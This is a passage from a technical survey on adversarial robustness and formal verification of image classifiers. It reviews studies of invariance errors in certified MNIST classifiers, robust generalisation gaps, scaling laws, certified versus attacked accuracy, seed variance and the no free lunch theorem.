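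Hasan's theorem rules out proving together that a case is compliant and that its complexity exceeds a given level. The obstacle is the claim about complexity, which a safety verifier does not need to prove, so the theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above that level. Compliance alone may be easy to establish. Suppose the input is a million random digits and the policy requires the output to equal the last one. Anyone can check this by looking at the last digit, however complex the string is. In general, if a program can check compliance, a proof system that can follow the program's steps can prove each compliant case. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, which would work only where compliance can be proved on its own. The theorem also does not involve training data or a distribution of inputs, so it has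 no bearing on whether a network generalises.

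## A digit classifier proved stable and still wrong

Researchers who prove local robustness usually assume that every input within a chosen distance of a reference point has the same true label as that point. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), using an MNIST classifier that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019. For 87% of the test digits, this classifier provably gives the digit's original label to every picture within a max-norm distance of 0.4.

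Tramèr and colleagues altered test digits within that distance and asked people to read them. The classifier agreed with people on about 60% of the digits altered by a program, but on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, and the classifier kept giving its original answers as the certificate guaranteed, but many of the pictures now looked to people like a different digit.

### Turning one digit into another

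The program takes a test digit, say a 1, and searches the training set for a similar picture of a different digit. It tries many versions of each candidate, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These changes are assumed not to alter the digit's label. Tramèr and colleagues allowed only the target digits that gave more convincing results, so a 1 always moves towards a 7 or a 4. The program then changes each pixel's value in the original towards its value in the target, by no more than the limit.

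With a limit of 0.4, a pixel that is black in the original and white in the target rises from 0 to 0.4, and a pixel that is white in the original and black in the target falls from 1 to 0.6. New strokes therefore appear in grey, while unwanted old strokes fade but remain brighter than the new ones, which matters for some classifiers. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper by the same five researchers, describes a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at 0.5. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes of less than about 0.5 rarely alter the rounded image, and the classifier is very stable. But a 1 and a picture that people read as a 4 can become identical after rounding.

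To make the handmade digits, one of the researchers took 50 random test pictures and tried to change which digit each one showed, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

### What people saw

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered ones. People are very reliable on ordinary MNIST digits. All of them gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered pictures, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. The altered digits often changed their answer:

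| Largest change to a pixel | Altered by | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Another version of the program limits how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes. It changed people's answers for 55% of the digits, and in those cases it altered an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

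Some of the relabelled digits were probably ambiguous. Tramèr and colleagues say they required at least 70% of people to agree on the new digit, but in the fuller count that Jacobsen and colleagues give for the program's digits at 0.3, only 14 of the 100 pictures met that threshold. Another 74 met it for the old digit, and 12 met it for neither. The 21% in the table therefore seems to include every picture whose most common answer changed.

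The certified classifier gave the original label to 96% of the program's digits at 0.4, so it would look almost perfect if scored in the usual way, against the original labels. When it was scored against people's answers, its accuracy was 63% according to the paper's results section and 60% according to the introduction. People relabelled 37% of the digits, so a classifier that ignored the alterations would be expected to score 63%.

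For the handmade digits, the certificate can even prove the classifier wrong. People gave 88% of these digits a new label. If the certificate covers 87% of the originals, as it does for the whole test set, then at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of the handmade digits have a new label but are guaranteed to get the old one from the classifier.

Other classifiers built for stability also did badly. On digits that people had relabelled after the program made changes of size 0.4, a network with no defence matched people's labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, which had scored 60% robust accuracy against attacks of the same size, matched them 8% of the time. These percentages come from fewer than 40 pictures, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, and found that the larger the change a network could resist, the less often it matched people's labels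 on the altered digits.

### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

A classifier that is correct at a reference point x, so that f(x) = c(x), can go wrong in two opposite ways on an altered input x′ within ε of x.

- In a **sensitivity error**, the true label stays the same but the output changes: c(x′) = c(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- In an **invariance error**, the true label changes but the output stays the same: c(x′) ≠ c(x) and f(x′) = f(x).

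Tramèr and colleagues count an invariance error only if x′ still has a recognisable label, so blurring a digit beyond recognition does not count. A certificate that the prediction is constant throughout the ball rules out every sensitivity error in it, but it also guarantees an invariance error wherever the true label changes inside the ball.

Choosing a smaller radius helps only partly. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 10, the true label is A up to 4 and B above 4, and the reference point is 3. The true label changes if the input rises by more than 1, but stays the same however far the input falls.

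| Radius | Inputs covered | Covered inputs where a stable classifier is wrong | Inputs labelled A without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 4 | none | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 4 to 6 | none |

A radius of 2 is too large on the right and too small on the left, because the correct region runs from 0 to 4 and no ball centred on 3 covers exactly that interval. The mismatch can be far worse for pictures, which have 784 or more dimensions instead of one. A handwritten 7 shifted sideways by a few pixels is still a 7, although some pixels turn from black to white, a max-norm change of nearly 1. A well-chosen change of 0.4 can alter the picture so that it is no longer a 7.

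### Why the test set did not reveal the errors

The certified classifier was accurate on MNIST's test set but got half or more of the handmade digits wrong. This happened because MNIST's digits are centred and straightened. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large collection of such digits might not contain their altered pictures.

They illustrate this with an invented task, simplified here to two numbers per input. The first number is always 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1. In general, it is almost unrelated to the label, but in the tidied dataset its sign matches the label 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second number is therefore 99% accurate on the test set. Reversing that number's sign takes a change of at least 1, so the classifier also has a robust accuracy of 99% at a radius of 0.99. But changing the first number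 by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

MNIST contains real features of this sort. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and remains one when every pixel changes by 0.4, but it presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on randomly rotated and shifted digits to discourage reliance on such features. These networks' labels matched people's more often, though the networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

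These errors, unlike the failures that Goodfellow and Papernot emphasised in their 2017 post, are inside balls around digits with known labels, so collecting more reference points would not remove them. The errors do support Goodfellow and Papernot's remark that the ball is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

### Why a perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

One might hope to replace the max-norm with a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. In symbols, for all inputs x, x₁ and x₂,

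if c(x₁) = c(x) and c(x₂) ≠ c(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Their lemma states that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. The proof works in both directions.

Anyone with an aligned distance could build a nearest-neighbour classifier that is right on every digit, however unusual the handwriting. The classifier would store one correctly labelled picture of each of the ten digits and give a new picture the label of the nearest stored one. If the new picture is a 7, only the stored 7 has the same true label, so it is the nearest by the definition of an aligned distance.

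Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

The same reasoning applies to regions, which confirms that a perfect specification of the digits would already be a perfect classifier. It could still be useful if it were too slow or too large to deploy, as the lookup table was in the aircraft example. For handwriting, the nearest thing to a perfect specification is human judgement, which a verifier can't run.

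The lemma applies only to a distance that is correct for every pair of inputs. A useful certificate needs only a region in which the true label is constant, and that region may leave out most of the pictures with that label. In the one-number example, the ball from 2 to 4 is such a region, although it leaves out the numbers between 0 and 2. One can often find such a region without a perfect classifier, though it will cover fewer inputs.

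### Smaller radii and other pictures

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had achieved stability at large radii. Its pixels are nearly all black or white and its classes are well separated, so a classifier can be accurate on the test set and still keep the same prediction when pixels change by 0.4. Most verification work on digits uses much smaller radii, between 0.007 and 0.1 in the examples described earlier. A change of 0.1 turns a black pixel only very dark grey, so the true label should change much less often.

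The mismatch between distance and meaning also occurs outside MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. The edit measures 19 in Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

Small radii are not completely safe on photographs either. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a very robust classifier at this radius and fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer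 fitted their labels. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the classifier.

These 727 pictures are about 7% of the test set. The raters were on average 25 percentage points more accurate on the original versions of the 2,629 photographs, so the alterations largely explain their errors. Three raters from the research team are a small sample and not an independent one, but the result shows that true labels can change within this radius, even though the nearest photographs of different classes are much further apart. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures and needlessly small for others. It proposes a separate radius for each picture, but each radius would still be the same in every direction.

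Shrinking the radius also leaves more of the input space without a guarantee, and robust classifiers can classify inputs there very differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four classifiers trained to be stable within 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers gave conflicting answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten judging each picture.

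On the pictures made to target it, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Exactly one classifier in each pair can match a person's choice, so a pair's average is 50% by design, but one classifier could have matched people much better than the rest. The search also picked pictures that exposed these four classifiers' weaknesses. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in the search, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people. The disagreement doesn't contradict the classifiers' robustness, because most of these pictures were probably far from any training photograph, and stability in small balls around those photographs does little to determine a classifier's answers elsewhere.

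### Regions closer to human judgement

A traffic sign means the same thing when the camera tilts, even if many pixels change, so a specification can require a constant answer for all tilts up to some angle. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies existing networks against such changes of viewpoint. The method proved the answer constant for 61% of the MNIST cases when the camera could roll by up to 5 degrees, but for only 5% when it could pitch up or down by the same amount. It proved nothing for the traffic-sign networks, partly because many runs timed out. Each specification covers only one kind of change, but an engineer can justify it without describing every possible sign.

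People can also set the limits directly. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) describes experiments in which 2,000 participants looked for cars in pictures with frost, blur, noise and five other kinds of distortion. A vision system must then keep working over the range of distortion that people tolerate.

Other researchers try to learn the region from data. Measures of visual similarity trained on human judgements are an obvious candidate, but they are neural networks with the same weakness as classifiers. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that imperceptible changes to an image can badly distort their results, and that the versions with certified stability match human judgement less well.

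*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ball with an ellipsoid. For each picture, the method finds the 500 most similar training pictures and measures the directions in which they vary. It then adds random noise to the picture many times, mostly along those directions, and takes the classifier's most common answer. The more often that answer appears, the larger the ellipsoid in which it stays the same, with 99.9% confidence. At a high noise setting, a smile classifier was correct and certified on 92 of 100 test faces, compared with 45 for the usual method, which adds equal noise in all directions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the same setting produces changes of different sizes in the two methods.

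The ellipsoid is closer to how real faces vary, but this can make invariance errors more likely. Niazi and colleagues observe that their noise alters smiles and opens or closes mouths, and the classifier is meant to detect smiles. They choose the neighbouring pictures by similarity, not label, so the ellipsoid can extend from a smiling face towards unsmiling ones. A certificate over that region could then require the answer "smile" for a face that isn't smiling.

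Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, address this problem by using the labels. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For a change δ to an input x, they define

threat(x, δ) = the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u,

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u, and g(x, u) is how far one can go along u before the true label changes. The permitted changes are those with a threat of at most 1. In the one-number example, only the step to the right is unsafe and g is 1, so the permitted region runs from 0 to 4, exactly as it should. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true labels never change within the permitted region, which removes the conflict between stability and correctness.

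As the lemma suggests, computing g exactly requires the true label of every input. The practical version estimates the unsafe directions from 50 training pictures of each other class, and assumes that the label changes halfway to each picture. On ImageNet, this version separated most ordinary distortions, such as blur and noise, from changes that turn one photograph into another of a different class. The max-norm could not separate them. But replacing a whole photograph changes it much more than the smallest edit that would alter its label, so this is a fairly easy test. The halfway rule is also a guess. Tramèr and colleagues moved black pixels at most two fifths of the way to white, and people still gave 88% of the handmade digits a new label.

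## Image classifiers that are robust on known images but not on new ones

The certified digit classifier made errors inside balls around digits with known labels. Goodfellow and Papernot worried more about the balls around legitimate inputs that a model has never seen. An experiment from the following year supports their concern. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network that withstood attacks on nearly every photograph in its training set, but on fewer than half of those in the test set.

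### The gap on CIFAR-10

Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training, the standard way to make a network robust. For each training picture, the algorithm searches the surrounding ball for the altered version on which the network's error is largest. It changes the picture in small steps, each in a direction that increases the error, and moves the picture back into the ball if a step takes it outside. It then adjusts the network to give the altered version the original label.

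On the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the network had an ordinary accuracy of about 87% but a robust accuracy of 47%, the best published figure at the time. Its robust accuracy on the training photographs was about 50 points higher, a difference called the robust generalisation gap. The network had learned to resist attacks on the training photographs without learning a rule that worked equally well on new ones. On MNIST, the same method gave a robust accuracy of about 90% and a small gap.

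The gap is good evidence for what Goodfellow and Papernot said about inputs near unseen ones, but it concerns training more than verification. Given a new photograph, a verifier can examine the ball around it and correctly report that the predicted class changes inside. For most new photographs, this network's prediction did not stay the same throughout the ball, so no verifier should have proved that it did.

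### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small for robust learning. To see how this could happen, they studied an artificial task that is simple enough for exact theorems. Each input x is a list of d measurements, and its label y is +1 or −1. An unknown list of numbers θ is the centre of the +1 class, and −θ is the centre of the other. Each example is its class centre plus random noise:

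x = yθ + σz,

where z is a list of independent draws from the standard bell curve and σ sets the amount of noise. The centres have a length of √d, so a typical measurement has a centre about 1 away from zero. The noise σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). With many measurements, each one is mostly noise, and a classifier has to combine them.

A simple way to train a classifier is to multiply each training example by its label, which centers both classes on θ, and take the average. This average, w, estimates θ with noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate, where n is the number of training examples. The classifier labels a new input by the sign of the score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

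Now suppose an attacker can change every measurement by up to ε. The most harmful attack moves each one against the sign of its weight, which pushes the score towards the wrong label by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The noise in w has little effect on the score of an ordinary input because positive and negative errors largely cancel, but they don't cancel in the attacker's sum, which adds absolute values. An estimate of θ can therefore be good enough for ordinary inputs and still leave the classifier vulnerable to attack.

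This example uses 10,000 measurements whose class centres are all +1 or −1, with noise of 5 and an ε of 0.5, a tenth of the noise. The scores below are multiplied by the true label, so a positive score means a correct answer.

| Training examples | Average score before the attack | Average reduction by the attack | Average score after the attack | Share of attacked inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
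| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | −10,300 | almost all |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | about 44% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | 4,200 | almost none |

With a single training example, the score of an ordinary input varies around 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The score is almost never negative, so the classifier is wrong on far fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs, yet it fails on almost every attacked one. The attack would lower the score of a classifier built from the exact θ by only 5,000, and that classifier would almost always be right. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the only obstacle to finding it is too little training data. A later section covers different limits, which apply to any classifier regardless of how much data is available.

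The same two quantities determine how many examples are needed. The average score is d, and the attacker can reduce it by at most about εd√(1 + σ²/n). For the score to stay positive, ε√(1 + σ²/n) must be comfortably below 1. When the noise is large, n must therefore be at least some constant times ε²σ², or ε²√d, since σ² grows in proportion to √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for a robust error rate of at most 1%, provided that ε is at most 1/4. One example is enough for an ordinary error rate of at most 1%.

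They also prove that no other learning method could do much better. Suppose θ is random. Given the n training examples, new inputs of the +1 class form a cloud around some centre m, and those of the −1 class form an identical cloud around −m. The attacker subtracts m from every +1 input and adds m to every −1 input. Both clouds are now centred on zero, so nothing distinguishes them, and any classifier will be wrong half the time on average.

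The attack is allowed as long as no coordinate of m exceeds ε. With few examples, little is known about θ, and m is close to zero. A typical coordinate has a size of about √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works whenever n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, which is within a logarithmic factor of the number of examples the averaging method needs. More computing power would not help the learner, because the examples don't contain the missing information. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, since m depends only on the training examples.

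The theorem applies to these bell-shaped clouds, and real photographs may behave differently. Schmidt and colleagues use another artificial task to show how much the distribution matters. In this task, every measurement is +1 or −1 and matches its class centre slightly more than half the time. A classifier that only adds up weighted measurements again needs many more examples to become robust. But if it first rounds every measurement to +1 or −1, the rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough.

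MNIST resembles this second task because its pixels are nearly all black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues built a similar thresholding step into their networks, the networks needed significantly fewer MNIST pictures to become robust. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. This helps explain why MNIST had almost no gap, although thresholding also makes a classifier ignore changes that turn one digit into another (see the previous section).

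More direct evidence comes from training networks on larger and larger parts of real image collections. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

### More data, synthetic images and scale

Later work supports the suspicion that CIFAR-10 was too small. It has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers now use image generators to produce more training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the robust CIFAR-10 classifier from the previous section on 300 million different synthetic pictures, with one real photograph for every seven synthetic ones. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 73.71% at a radius of 8/255, and its ordinary accuracy was 93.68%. Another of their networks was trained only on synthetic pictures and still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

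The best figure has since risen slightly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model withstands them on 75.28% of the test photographs. Robust accuracy on new photographs has clearly improved a great deal from 47%, although the attacks have changed since 2018. Progress on harder collections is more modest. The 30 robust models for ImageNet average 46.69% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255, half the radius used for CIFAR-10.

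Robustness also still reduces ordinary accuracy. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without robust training. The 98 robust models at this radius are on average 12 percentage points less accurate than that best model. When Bunzel compares each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average gap is 7.6 points.

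Since these are test figures, they don't show how much of the remaining shortfall is a gap between training and test photographs. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks to measure the effect of scale, and in those runs a network saw almost every synthetic picture only once. They summarised the results in a formula for the network's average error score, or loss, on attacked test photographs:

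loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks and more pictures shrink the first two terms but leave E unchanged. E is smaller when the synthetic pictures resemble real ones more closely.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the networks studied, which had at most 316 million parameters, and a better training method could change them.

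Missing the last 10% of accuracy may not be a failure of generalisation, because people averaged only about 90% on the same attacked photographs, assuming they would be right wherever the network was. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the 727 pictures that no longer fitted their labels, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network still failed on about a fifth of the remaining pictures, even though people could see the right answer.

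### Proofs on new photographs

All these robust accuracies are upper limits, because an untried attack might have succeeded. A verifier provides a lower limit, the share of test pictures on which the network is both correct and provably stable. The two limits can be far apart, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) found by comparing two kinds of network with the same seven-layer design. One kind was trained against attacks alone, and the other was trained to imitate the first under attack while also keeping tight interval bounds, the simple bounds from the two-neuron example. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 photographs that the networks had not trained on.

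| Radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under attack | Proved correct and stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Against attacks | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of the 10 pictures tried |
| 2/255 | For verification | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Against attacks | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of the 10 pictures tried |
| 8/255 | For verification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The true robust accuracy of the network in the last row is known to lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. For the network in the row above, the verifier proved nothing in 1,000 seconds per picture. That network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can yet prove it. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at this radius is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialised design that limits how quickly the output can change. The most robust model on RobustBench withstands attacks on nearly twice as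 many pictures.

The proof is also possible for new photographs. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on photographs from outside the training set, and an engineer could run it on each photograph that arrives in use, without listing the reference points in advance. But this would take computing time for every photograph, and without a label the proof would establish only that the answer is stable.

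### A perfect sample and an unstable next input

An engineer may instead verify that a network is robust on a large sample and hope that it is also robust on later inputs. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* that it may not be, even when it classifies every possible input correctly.

The construction is easiest to picture when each input has two measurements and can be plotted as a point. The network outputs 1 for points inside or on the edge of a square that is centred on the origin and extends 0.85 in each direction. It outputs 0 for points outside the square. Inputs with the true label 0 lie well outside it, for example at (1, 0). Inputs with the true label 1 lie at the corners of a smaller square, at (±0.71, ±0.71). These corners are about 0.14 inside the larger square's edge, so small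 changes to these inputs don't change the output.

Bastounis and colleagues then move one corner outwards to (0.85, 0.85), which is a corner of the network's square. The network still classifies this input correctly, but an arbitrarily small push outwards changes the answer. Half of all inputs have label 1, and these are split equally among four corners, so the moved corner has probability 1/8.

With n measurements, the smaller square becomes a cube with 2ⁿ corners, each with a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If k of them are moved, the next input is unstable with probability

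p = k/2ⁿ⁺¹,

and the probability that M independent samples contain no unstable input is

(1 − p)ᴹ.

Suppose that p is 1/10,000, meaning that one legitimate input in 10,000 is unstable, and the engineer verifies 10,000 samples. The probability that the network is provably stable around every sampled input is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 50,000 samples, that probability falls to about 0.7%. A large sample with no unstable inputs is therefore good evidence that p is small, but it can't show that p is zero. A later section turns this evidence into a numerical bound.

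When p is large enough to matter in ordinary use, a sample of manageable size will probably reveal the instability. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that reducing the risk requires certifying the network on a number of inputs that grows exponentially with n, but this is too pessimistic for most purposes. If only one corner is moved and the inputs have 784 measurements, as MNIST pictures do, p is about 10⁻²³⁶. No feasible sample would contain the unstable input, but no ordinary user would ever encounter it either, so it would matter only to an attacker who could choose the starting input.

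The distributions are also artificial. Bastounis and colleagues choose the network first and then place rare inputs exactly on the boundary between its answers, whereas real photographs aren't chosen by an opponent who has studied the network. The theorem rules out a guarantee for the next input that holds whatever the distribution, but it doesn't estimate how often real inputs are unstable. The formula gives the chance that M independent draws all miss an event of probability p, whether or not a neural network is involved, and for real data p has to be measured. Running a sound verifier on the next input would also expose the problem, because it would never certify the moved corner.

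Another part of the theorem is closer to practice. It keeps all the corners of the smaller square in place and compares the original network with one whose square passes exactly through them. Both are right on every input, but the second is unstable at every input with label 1, about half of all inputs. The internal numbers of the two networks can be almost identical. Ordinary training doesn't favor the stable one, because it measures only errors on the training inputs themselves. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could distinguish them, since it also measures errors on altered inputs, but checking every possible alteration may be too slow when there are many measurements.

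### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

Real networks with nearly equal accuracy can also differ widely in stability. Le and Cao's ten MNIST classifiers, described earlier, differed only in their seed, the number that starts the random choices made in training. Yet the share of pictures that a verifier proved stable differed by as much as 83 percentage points between the best and worst classifiers.

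Le and Cao repeated the experiment with photographs of the Martian surface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The task is to determine whether a photograph shows frost, which matters for choosing where future missions should look for habitable environments. They reduced the photographs to the size and greyscale format of MNIST pictures and trained ten networks to about 84% accuracy.

They then tested whether a network with many proofs on some pictures also has many on others. For each collection, they split the 100 test pictures in half and counted each network's proofs in each half. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of counts would mean that one perfectly predicts the other, and 0 would mean that it doesn't predict the other at all.

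| Pictures | Radius | Average share proved stable | Standard deviation across networks | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
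| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

On MNIST, a network with robustness proofs for many of one set of 50 digits also had them for many of the other 50, so the share of provable digits seems to be a property of each network and not an accident of the sample. This is encouraging for learning about new inputs from a sample, because an engineer could choose the best of the ten networks on one half of the digits and expect it to do well on the other.

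Le and Cao conclude from the Mars photographs that such a choice can't be relied on in general. The warning is reasonable, but the low correlations are weak evidence that proofs fail to carry over to new pictures. With only ten networks, a correlation below about 0.63 can't be statistically distinguished from zero. The Mars networks also differed much less from one another than the MNIST ones did. When networks are nearly equal, their order can easily change depending on which 50 pictures happen to fall in each half. Each Mars network might therefore have a similar share of proofs in both halves despite the low correlations.

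The large spread on MNIST also depends on the radius. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the average share of proofs falls by about 30 percentage points for each increase of 0.001. A network that tolerates changes only 0.001 larger than another could therefore have a share about 30 points higher, so the networks needn't differ enormously in how much change they tolerate.

Le and Cao also compare the spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives confidence intervals. The largest improvement is 9.85 points, so they argue that some reported progress could be due to lucky seeds. However, they used ordinary training, while work on certified robustness generally uses special methods. One of the networks that Melis and colleagues trained for verification was provably right on 98.53% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 0.1, over ten times the radii here. The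 seed may matter much less for such networks. Le and Cao tested only one design, a small network with four layers, and describe their results as preliminary.

### Current frontier models

The leading language models of 2026, which also accept images, are far larger than the networks verifiers handle, so evidence about their reliability comes from testing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. A variant may rename the people or objects, reorder the clauses or change the layout of a picture, but it requires the same skill and should be equally difficult.

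Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often each model would be right on all 16 tries at a family of four questions, with four tries per question. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

Any model that makes mistakes will score lower when it has to be right 16 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it usually got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes answered correctly.

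The inconsistent answers are a kind of instability that the image classifiers in the earlier examples don't have. Those classifiers normally give the same output for the same picture. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers.

Small changes to a question also mattered. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. The models often had trouble with the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

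These results measure whether a model is correct on variants of a known question, which local robustness doesn't measure. The variants are close to the original in meaning, although they may differ in many pixels or words, and no attacker designed them to cause a mistake. They can also have different right answers, so a model can't do well just by repeating the same answer. But the score comes from a limited number of tries, and a perfect score on four versions of a question would not prove that the model can answer a fifth.

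The scores also can't serve as error rates for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small group of earlier models had failed, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection is less likely to have singled out those models' own weaknesses. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models. The researchers didn't give people the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so the study doesn't show whether the models are less consistent than people.

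## Two concentric spheres and the limits on any classifier

More training data can help when a robust classifier exists but the learner has not found it. Other limits apply to every classifier, no matter how much data is available. Goodfellow and Papernot were considering such a limit when they asked whether the no free lunch theorem extends to classifiers under attack.

### The no free lunch theorem

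David Wolpert published the no free lunch theorem in 1996. As Goodfellow and Papernot state it, all algorithms that learn classification from labelled examples have the same accuracy on new test points when averaged over all possible datasets.

For example, suppose the only possible inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 11 and 12, and each has the label A or B. The training set contains only the input 1, with the label A. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the other three. One learner, the copier, gives every new input the label of the nearest training input, so it always predicts A. Another, the contrarian, predicts B for every new input.

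| True labels of 2, 11 and 12 | Copier's correct answers | Contrarian's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 3 | 0 |
| A, A, B | 2 | 1 |
| A, B, A | 2 | 1 |
| A, B, B | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, A | 2 | 1 |
| B, A, B | 1 | 2 |
| B, B, A | 1 | 2 |
| B, B, B | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other learner also averages 1.5, because any answer it gives for an input is right in exactly four of the eight rows. A digit reader can still be accurate, because handwriting has patterns, while the theorem's average gives every labelling the same weight and most labellings of a large domain have no pattern. The theorem shows that learning requires some assumption that connects new inputs to old ones.

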